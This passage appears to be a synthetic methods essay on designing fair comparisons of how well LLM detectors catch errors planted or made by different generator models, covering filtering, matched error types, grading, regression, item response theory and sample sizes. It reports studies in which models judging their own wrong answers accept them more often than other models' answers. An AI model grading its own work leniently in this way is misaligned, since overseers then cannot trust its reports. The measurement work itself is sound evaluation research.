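Some apparent false alarms are justified, even on solutions that human annotators marked as correct. In the study of earlier audits and repairs, one of the researchers manually reviewed 50 of Ministral's flags on such solutions. Of these, 41 were plainly wrong and 8 were defensible under a stricter reading. In the remaining case, the annotators' label was probably wrong.

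Leaving correct items out of a test does less harm to a comparison of two generators if both plant errors in the same papers. The unaltered text is then the same for both, so a detector with a fixed threshold has the same false alarm rate for both, and a lower catch rate implies a lower d′. This doesn't hold for unprompted errors, because each generator also writes its own correct answers, and the detector may flag one generator's correct answers more often than the other's.

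Even when errors are planted, the generator's rewriting may make a passage look more or less suspicious regardless of the error. Measuring this effect would require passages that the same generator reworded without introducing an error, which FLAWS does not include.

### Missed errors per answer

Someone who relies on a generator's answers needs to know how many errors escape per 100 answers, as well as the miss rate:

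missed errors per 100 answers = 100 × share of answers that are wrong × miss rate

The detector misses 83% of the errors made by Qwen3-32B, a strong generator, and 32% of those made by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak one. Suppose, to use invented error rates, that Qwen is wrong 10% of the time and Llama 50%. The detector would then miss 8.3 errors per 100 answers from Qwen and 16 from Llama. If Llama's error rate stays at 50%, the detector misses fewer errors from Qwen as long as Qwen is wrong less than about 19% of the time.

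The detector helps very little with the strong generator. Out of every 100 answers, it removes 1.7 of the 10 wrong ones. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also rejects 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are mistaken. The accepted answers are then 91% accurate, compared with 90% before filtering.

Whether such checking is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculated the number of each for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. Without an account of the assistant's checks, the detectors would miss 7 errors and raise 195 false alarms. With a detailed account, they would miss none and raise 300 false alarms. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

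The number of missed errors also depends on which tasks people give each generator. If they use the strong generator for harder work, where it is wrong 30% of the time, and the detector still misses 83% of those errors, about 25 errors per 100 answers will go undetected. That is more than the detector misses from the weak generator on its easier tasks.

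## How should a fair comparison be designed and analysed?

The errors a detector misses depend partly on the tasks people give each generator, so researchers have to decide which errors their claim covers before they collect any.

### Which errors should count?

| Errors in the test | Practical question |
|---|---|
| All the errors a generator makes in ordinary use | How many mistakes will get past the detector if we use this generator? |
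| Errors that each generator makes on the same material | Would another generator's errors be easier to catch if the work stayed the same? |
| Errors left after the generator's own checks | How much does an outside detector add to a system that already checks itself? |

Comparing detection rates over all errors can give very different results from comparing them on matched tasks. Suppose a detector catches 70% of model A's errors and 60% of model B's on easy tasks, and 40% and 30% on hard ones. People give B most of the hard work, so 80% of A's errors but 20% of B's come from easy tasks. Over all errors, the detector catches 64% of A's and 36% of B's. If each model's errors are instead split evenly between easy and hard tasks, it catches 55% and 45%. Someone deciding how closely to watch B in its present job needs the 28-point gap, while someone considering moving B's work to A needs the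 10-point gap.

Zhou and colleagues compared generators on the same problems, using only those that every generator had got wrong at least once. This set depends on which generators are included. Adding a stronger one removes the problems it always solves, which can change the catch rates for all the others even though their errors have not changed. If the list of problems is published, researchers can reuse it in later studies.

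Researchers also have to decide whether their result is about only the items they tested or about a wider population. A claim about "GPT-5's errors", for example, is about the wider population. *New Report*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, calls accuracy on the tested items benchmark accuracy and accuracy across the wider population generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

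### Planting comparable errors

When a study compares the errors that two models plant in scientific papers, both generators should work on the same papers and, ideally, undermine the same claims. In FLAWS, each generator chose its own claims, and GPT-5 listed more than twice as many per paper. A person or an unrelated model could instead draw up one list for both generators. If a generator refuses or produces nothing usable for a claim, the researchers should drop that claim for both generators and report which one failed.

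Sharing material also makes the comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores that two models answered the same problems, and each solves about half of them, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging each model's results over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain would be smaller for planted errors, because two generators working on the same paper still write different errors.

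Researchers can assign each claim an error type at random, such as an omission or a wrong assumption, and give both generators the same assignment. They can also limit the number of words changed, and have people who don't know which generator made each error rate how badly it damages the claim. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't properly answer, compared generators on matched alterations and kept every result. All the generators were good at creating contradictions and false premises but struggled to create cases with missing information. A matched test may therefore lose more omissions than contradictions unless researchers ask for extra omissions.

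Matching can also remove part of what a study is meant to measure. If B's errors are hard to detect because B tends to produce omissions, assigning both generators the same error types will hide this. A second version without assigned types would show how much each generator's own mix of error types affects detection.

Each paper also needs versions without a planted error. The original version gives the ordinary false alarm rate. Park and colleagues included sound explanations for this purpose and reported the false alarm rate beside the catch rate for each type of flaw. Each generator should also reword the target passage without changing its meaning. These reworded versions show whether detectors flag a generator's writing even when it is correct.

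The harmless rewordings can change the conclusion. Suppose a detector quotes the target passage in 30% of the papers with A's errors and 21% of those with B's. If it also quotes the passage in 12% of the papers with A's harmless rewordings and 3% of those with B's, the error itself adds 18 points for both models.

Experts should then check whether each error is valid, without knowing which model planted it or which detectors found it. An expert who knows that every detector missed an error may be quicker to call it invalid. Mixing in harmless rewordings shows whether the experts are accepting everything as an error. Discarding the cases experts disagree on would remove many of the subtlest errors, so it is better to report the results with and without them.

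Researchers studying unprompted errors can give every generator the same problems, collect many attempts at each, and then sort the wrong attempts by error type or final answer, since they can't assign error types in advance.

### Grading and running the detectors

One grader, unrelated to the generators, should score all the results. In FLAWS, each generator helped to grade the detection of its own errors. Self-grading can be biased in either direction, so there is no simple correction for it. On one of RefusalBench's two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4's alterations passed 75.7% of its own checks, compared with 97.3% of cross-model checks. Other models favoured themselves by up to 25.8 percentage points.

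*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of separate grading. It tested six models on questions about medical images and used a text-only model to grade their answers. The grader received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, but not that model's name or any detector's verdict. An expert working independently agreed with the grader on 98 of 100 answers. For errors in papers, the same unrelated grader could also write the answer keys, so that both sets follow the same rules about which passages count.

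Jin and colleagues also used a fully crossed design, in which each of the six models judged every wrong answer from all six without being told which model had written it. The 20,394 wrong answers yielded 122,364 verdicts. Studies with this design should report separate results for models judging their own errors, and also for pairs of models from the same family, as Lu and colleagues did. A study with only two generators should include several detectors from other developers, because the generators' own verdicts can't measure how hard the errors are for an unrelated model to detect.

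**Repeated runs.** A detector may find an error in one run and miss it in the next. Song compared pairs of review sessions, measuring overlap as the number of findings in both sessions divided by the number in either. The overlap was 52% to 62% for sessions with the same model and conditions, and 37% to 46% for sessions with different models. Much of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore be variation between runs.

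With n independent errors, r runs on each and a catch rate of p,

variance of the measured catch rate = p(1 − p)/n × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/r]

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same error. If ρ is 0.3, five runs per error reduce the standard error by about a third compared with one run. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce it by only 45%, because the test would still contain the same errors. After a few runs per error, adding new errors is usually better than adding more runs.

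*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* points out that two runs per error are enough to estimate ρ. To keep costs down, Park and colleagues repeated their test five times on a fixed subset of 50 explanations per condition. Lowering the temperature would make the runs more alike, but it could change what the detector finds. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce variance.

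### Separating generation from filtering

In FLAWS, the generator and the filter changed together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to apply both filters to both generators' errors and also test the unfiltered errors. Here are invented catch rates for detectors unrelated to either generator, with the log-odds in brackets:

| | Unfiltered | Filtered by A | Filtered by B |
|---|---|---|---|
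| A's errors | 50% (0.00) | 45% (−0.20) | 30% (−0.85) |
| B's errors | 45% (−0.20) | 40% (−0.41) | 22% (−1.27) |

A benchmark built like FLAWS would include only A's errors filtered by A (45%) and B's errors filtered by B (22%). The gap between them is −1.07 in log-odds, and the other cells show where it comes from:

- **Generation:** before any filtering, B's errors are harder than A's by −0.20.
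- **Filtering:** on A's errors, switching from A's filter to B's changes the log-odds from −0.20 to −0.85, a difference of −0.65.
- **Interaction:** B's filter lowers the log-odds by 0.85 on A's errors but by 1.07 on its own, which adds another −0.22.

Only about a fifth of the gap comes from the errors B writes. The interaction could arise because B is better at judging the difficulty of its own errors. If B tended to overlook easy errors in its own work, its filter would leave more of them in, and the interaction would have the opposite sign.

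Detectors need to check each error only once, even though there are six sets, because the filtered errors are subsets of the unfiltered ones. This works as long as the researchers record which errors each filter removed. They should record the results of the ratings and the searches separately, because the two steps removed very different shares of errors in FLAWS. A run used to filter errors can't also count as a test, since every surviving error would be one it had missed. Ovcharov avoided this problem by reporting results only from models not used in the selection.

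A strict filter makes the experiment expensive. In FLAWS, only 7% of GPT-5's errors passed every filtering step, so at that rate it would take about 5,300 errors to get 370 that pass. Researchers could save money by testing all the errors that pass but only a random tenth of the rejected ones, and giving each of those a weight of ten in the analysis.

### A separate filtering panel

Filtering both sets in the same way takes fewer resources. A panel of several models, none of them used as a generator or detector, tries to find each error, and the same rule is used for both sets to select which errors to keep. This prevents either generator from applying a more lenient standard than the other.

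The researchers should still report how many errors the panel removed from each set. If the panel kept 10% of A's errors and 30% of B's, that is evidence that B's errors are harder to detect. Comparing only the errors it kept could miss this difference, because those might be equally hard.

Filtering questions with a panel of models can also affect some models' scores more than others. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to filter its questions. To look for bias, it compared 15 models from those families with three from other families. It also checked whether a model that had done the filtering scored differently from others in its family. The second check is more informative, because a difference between the 15 models and the other three could reflect ability rather than bias.

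### Weighting the surviving errors

Another approach is to correct for the filter afterwards by weighting each surviving error by 1/s, where s is the probability that an error like it survives.

In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 errors are easy and half are hard, and one search lowers the catch rate from 35% to 25%. An easy error has a 40% chance of surviving the search and a hard one has a 90% chance. Counting each easy survivor 2.5 times (1/0.4) and each hard survivor 1.11 times (1/0.9) restores the original 500 of each and brings the catch rate back to 35%.

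After three searches, only 32 easy errors remain, and each must count 15.6 times. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends heavily on those 32. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

By this measure, the 397 surviving errors are worth only about 118 equally weighted ones.

Weighting fails if some errors have no chance of surviving the filter, because no surviving errors can represent them. Ovcharov's exam questions come close to this case. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,419 of them correctly in all eight attempts, and a filter that removes every question answered correctly five or more times will almost never keep one of these.

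The probability s is also hard to estimate. FLAWS ran its filter once, which shows that an error survived but not how likely it was to survive. Five more runs would help, but an error with s = 0.1 would survive none of them 59% of the time, leaving no usable estimate. Ovcharov's filtering run didn't record the number of right answers to each question, so other researchers can't calculate weights from the released data.

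Researchers could instead predict s from features such as the type and length of the error. This works only if those features capture everything that affects both survival and detection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that a correlation of only 0.029 between a model response's satisfaction score and its selection was enough to bias the unweighted averages. Larger samples didn't remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

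Assumptions about selection can't be tested on the selected data alone. The same paper therefore recommends a probability sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection. In the filtering experiment, testing a random tenth of the rejected errors provides such a sample.

### A model for the verdicts

A regression for the whole experiment needs these terms:

log-odds of a catch = μ + β (detector) + γ (generator) + δ (detector and generator together) + u (source item) + v (error)

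The constant μ sets the overall level, and β and γ have the same meaning as in the FLAWS regression. The δ term allows a detector to do better or worse on one generator's errors than β and γ predict. With five detectors and two generators, δ has four free values, which a small study can't estimate well. A simpler version replaces δ with one term for own-model pairs and another for same-family pairs. The filtering experiment also needs a term for the filter and one for the interaction between filter and generator.

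The last two terms are random effects. The model assumes that their values follow normal curves centred on zero and estimates how widely they vary, instead of estimating a separate, unrestricted value for every paper and error. The value of u is low for a paper that makes all its errors hard to find, and v is low for an error that is hard for every detector to find.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a random effect for each paper in one of its comparisons of human and AI reviews. When several detectors check the same errors, the statistical model also needs a random effect for each error. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for the subject only, the standard error of a difference between two language models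 was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130.

Adding v makes comparisons between detectors more precise, because the detectors check the same errors. It usually increases the standard error of γ, because each generator makes different errors. Ten verdicts on one error give less information about its generator than one verdict on each of ten errors. A model without v treats them as equally informative, which makes the standard error of γ too small.

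Jin and colleagues fitted a similar model to their 122,364 verdicts, with terms for the detector, the generator and the dataset, a separate own-model term for each detector, and random effects for the question, the input and each combination of question and detector. After accounting for how lenient each detector was and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six detectors were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

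In FLAWS, the own-model effect was too small to distinguish from zero. One likely reason this differs from Jin and colleagues' result is that they studied unprompted errors, which a model has already treated as correct once. But their models were also much smaller, and their questions were about medical images.

Models may also favour their own right answers, so Jin and colleagues ran a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). However, when measured in odds ratios, the difference between right and wrong answers wasn't significant for any single detector after correction for multiple tests. Some of the own-model effect therefore seems to be a general preference, and researchers who tested only wrong answers would have mistaken all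 of it for a weakness in detecting errors.

Estimates of γ from different kinds of regression aren't directly comparable. Adding random effects usually moves γ further from zero, because γ then measures the change for an error of a given difficulty, not the change in the average catch rate. If the combined random effects had a standard deviation of 1.7 in log-odds, the gap of −0.49 in FLAWS would become about −0.7, even though the catch rates would be the same.

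### The link to item response theory

Item response theory was developed for exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

log-odds of a right answer = ability of the person − difficulty of the question

The regression is a Rasch model in which detectors take the place of people and errors take the place of questions. A detector's ability is β, and an error's difficulty is −(γ + u + v), apart from the constant and any interaction. The model explains part of each error's difficulty by its generator and source.

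*Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) explains that many regressions include random effects only to estimate uncertainty correctly, while researchers using item response theory are interested in the values of those effects. Here, the values of v show which individual errors are hard, regardless of who planted them.

NIST did this for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with results from 22 models. The chemistry questions were particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. In a detection study, the errors with the most extreme difficulty estimates deserve a second human check, because an invalid error also looks very hard to detect. However, five verdicts are too few to estimate one error's difficulty precisely.

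Some versions of item response theory also give each question a slope, which shows how sharply it separates strong examinees from weak ones. A negative slope means that better detectors are less likely to flag the error, which suggests that the text labelled as an error may be correct.

### Why resampling should be by source item

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty without all the assumptions of a regression. It draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and repeats the analysis. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

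Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole source items, such as papers, with all their errors and verdicts. Xi and colleagues instead resampled the 713 paper-error pairs. At least 90 papers had errors from both generators, so a sample could include one of those errors without the other. Resampling pairs probably made little difference in FLAWS, but it would matter if both generators had planted several errors in every paper. It would then make a detector's overall catch rate look too certain. It could also make the gap between generators look less certain than it is, because it would ignore that both generators' errors were in the same papers.

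*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because rewordings of one question aren't independent. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, with groups of 8 to 24 related questions, the correct standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored the groups.

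Resampling papers doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of detectors. If the claim is that one generator's errors are harder for models in general to detect, the detectors are also a sample, drawn from all models, and five are too few to estimate how much detectors vary. Reporting the gap separately for each detector at least shows whether the five agree.

### How many errors does a study need?

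Suppose the true catch rates are 30% and 21%, which is about the size of the gap in FLAWS. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level (80% power), the number of independent errors per generator is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average, 0.255. This gives (1.208 + 0.516)²/0.0081 ≈ 367, or about 370. The answer changes a lot with the catch rates:

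| Catch rates | Odds ratio | Errors needed per generator |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 38% | 0.61 | about 270 |
| 30% and 21% | 0.62 | about 370 |
| 95% and 92% | 0.61 | about 1,060 |
| 30% and 25% | 0.78 | about 1,250 |

The first three rows have almost the same odds ratio, but a study needs far more errors to reveal an effect of that size when the detector catches nearly all of them. As detectors improve, studies will have to use more errors or harder material.

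The calculation assumes one verdict per error and no relation between errors. Suppose each generator plants five errors in every paper, and verdicts on errors in the same paper have a correlation of 0.1. If the generators use different papers, the number of errors needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 520. If they use the same papers, and a difficult paper makes both generators' errors equally harder to find, the differences between papers cancel out and the number falls to about 330. Averaging over five detectors whose verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.4 would reduce the original 370 to about 190.

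An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect. In a design with two generators, two filters and separate errors in each of the four cells, detecting an interaction as large as the generator effect takes about four times as many errors as detecting the generator effect itself.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can do the basic calculation and simulate tests in which the same items are difficult for both models. When each paper contains several errors, researchers can simulate datasets from the full regression with plausible values for each term, analyse them as planned, and count how often they find the effect.

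Comparing more generators also increases the risk of finding a false difference. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes with four identical models, testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests reduced this to 4%. In the real comparison of six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

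### A reporting checklist

- State which errors the claim covers and whether it extends beyond the items tested.
- Give the exact generators, detectors and instructions, including whether each model reasoned at length.
- Give the number of source items and errors left after every step, separately for each generator.
- Report the share of valid errors in blind human checks and how often the experts agreed.
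- Name the grader, and compare its verdicts with human ones for each generator.
- Show the catch rate and false alarm rate for every pair of generator and detector, and mark own-model and same-family pairs.
- Give the gap in log-odds, with an interval from resampling source items, and say how many comparisons the study made.
- Report the number of runs per error and how strongly results within a source item are related. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends always giving this correlation and the number of groups.
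- Publish every verdict, including those of the filters, along with the errors they rejected.
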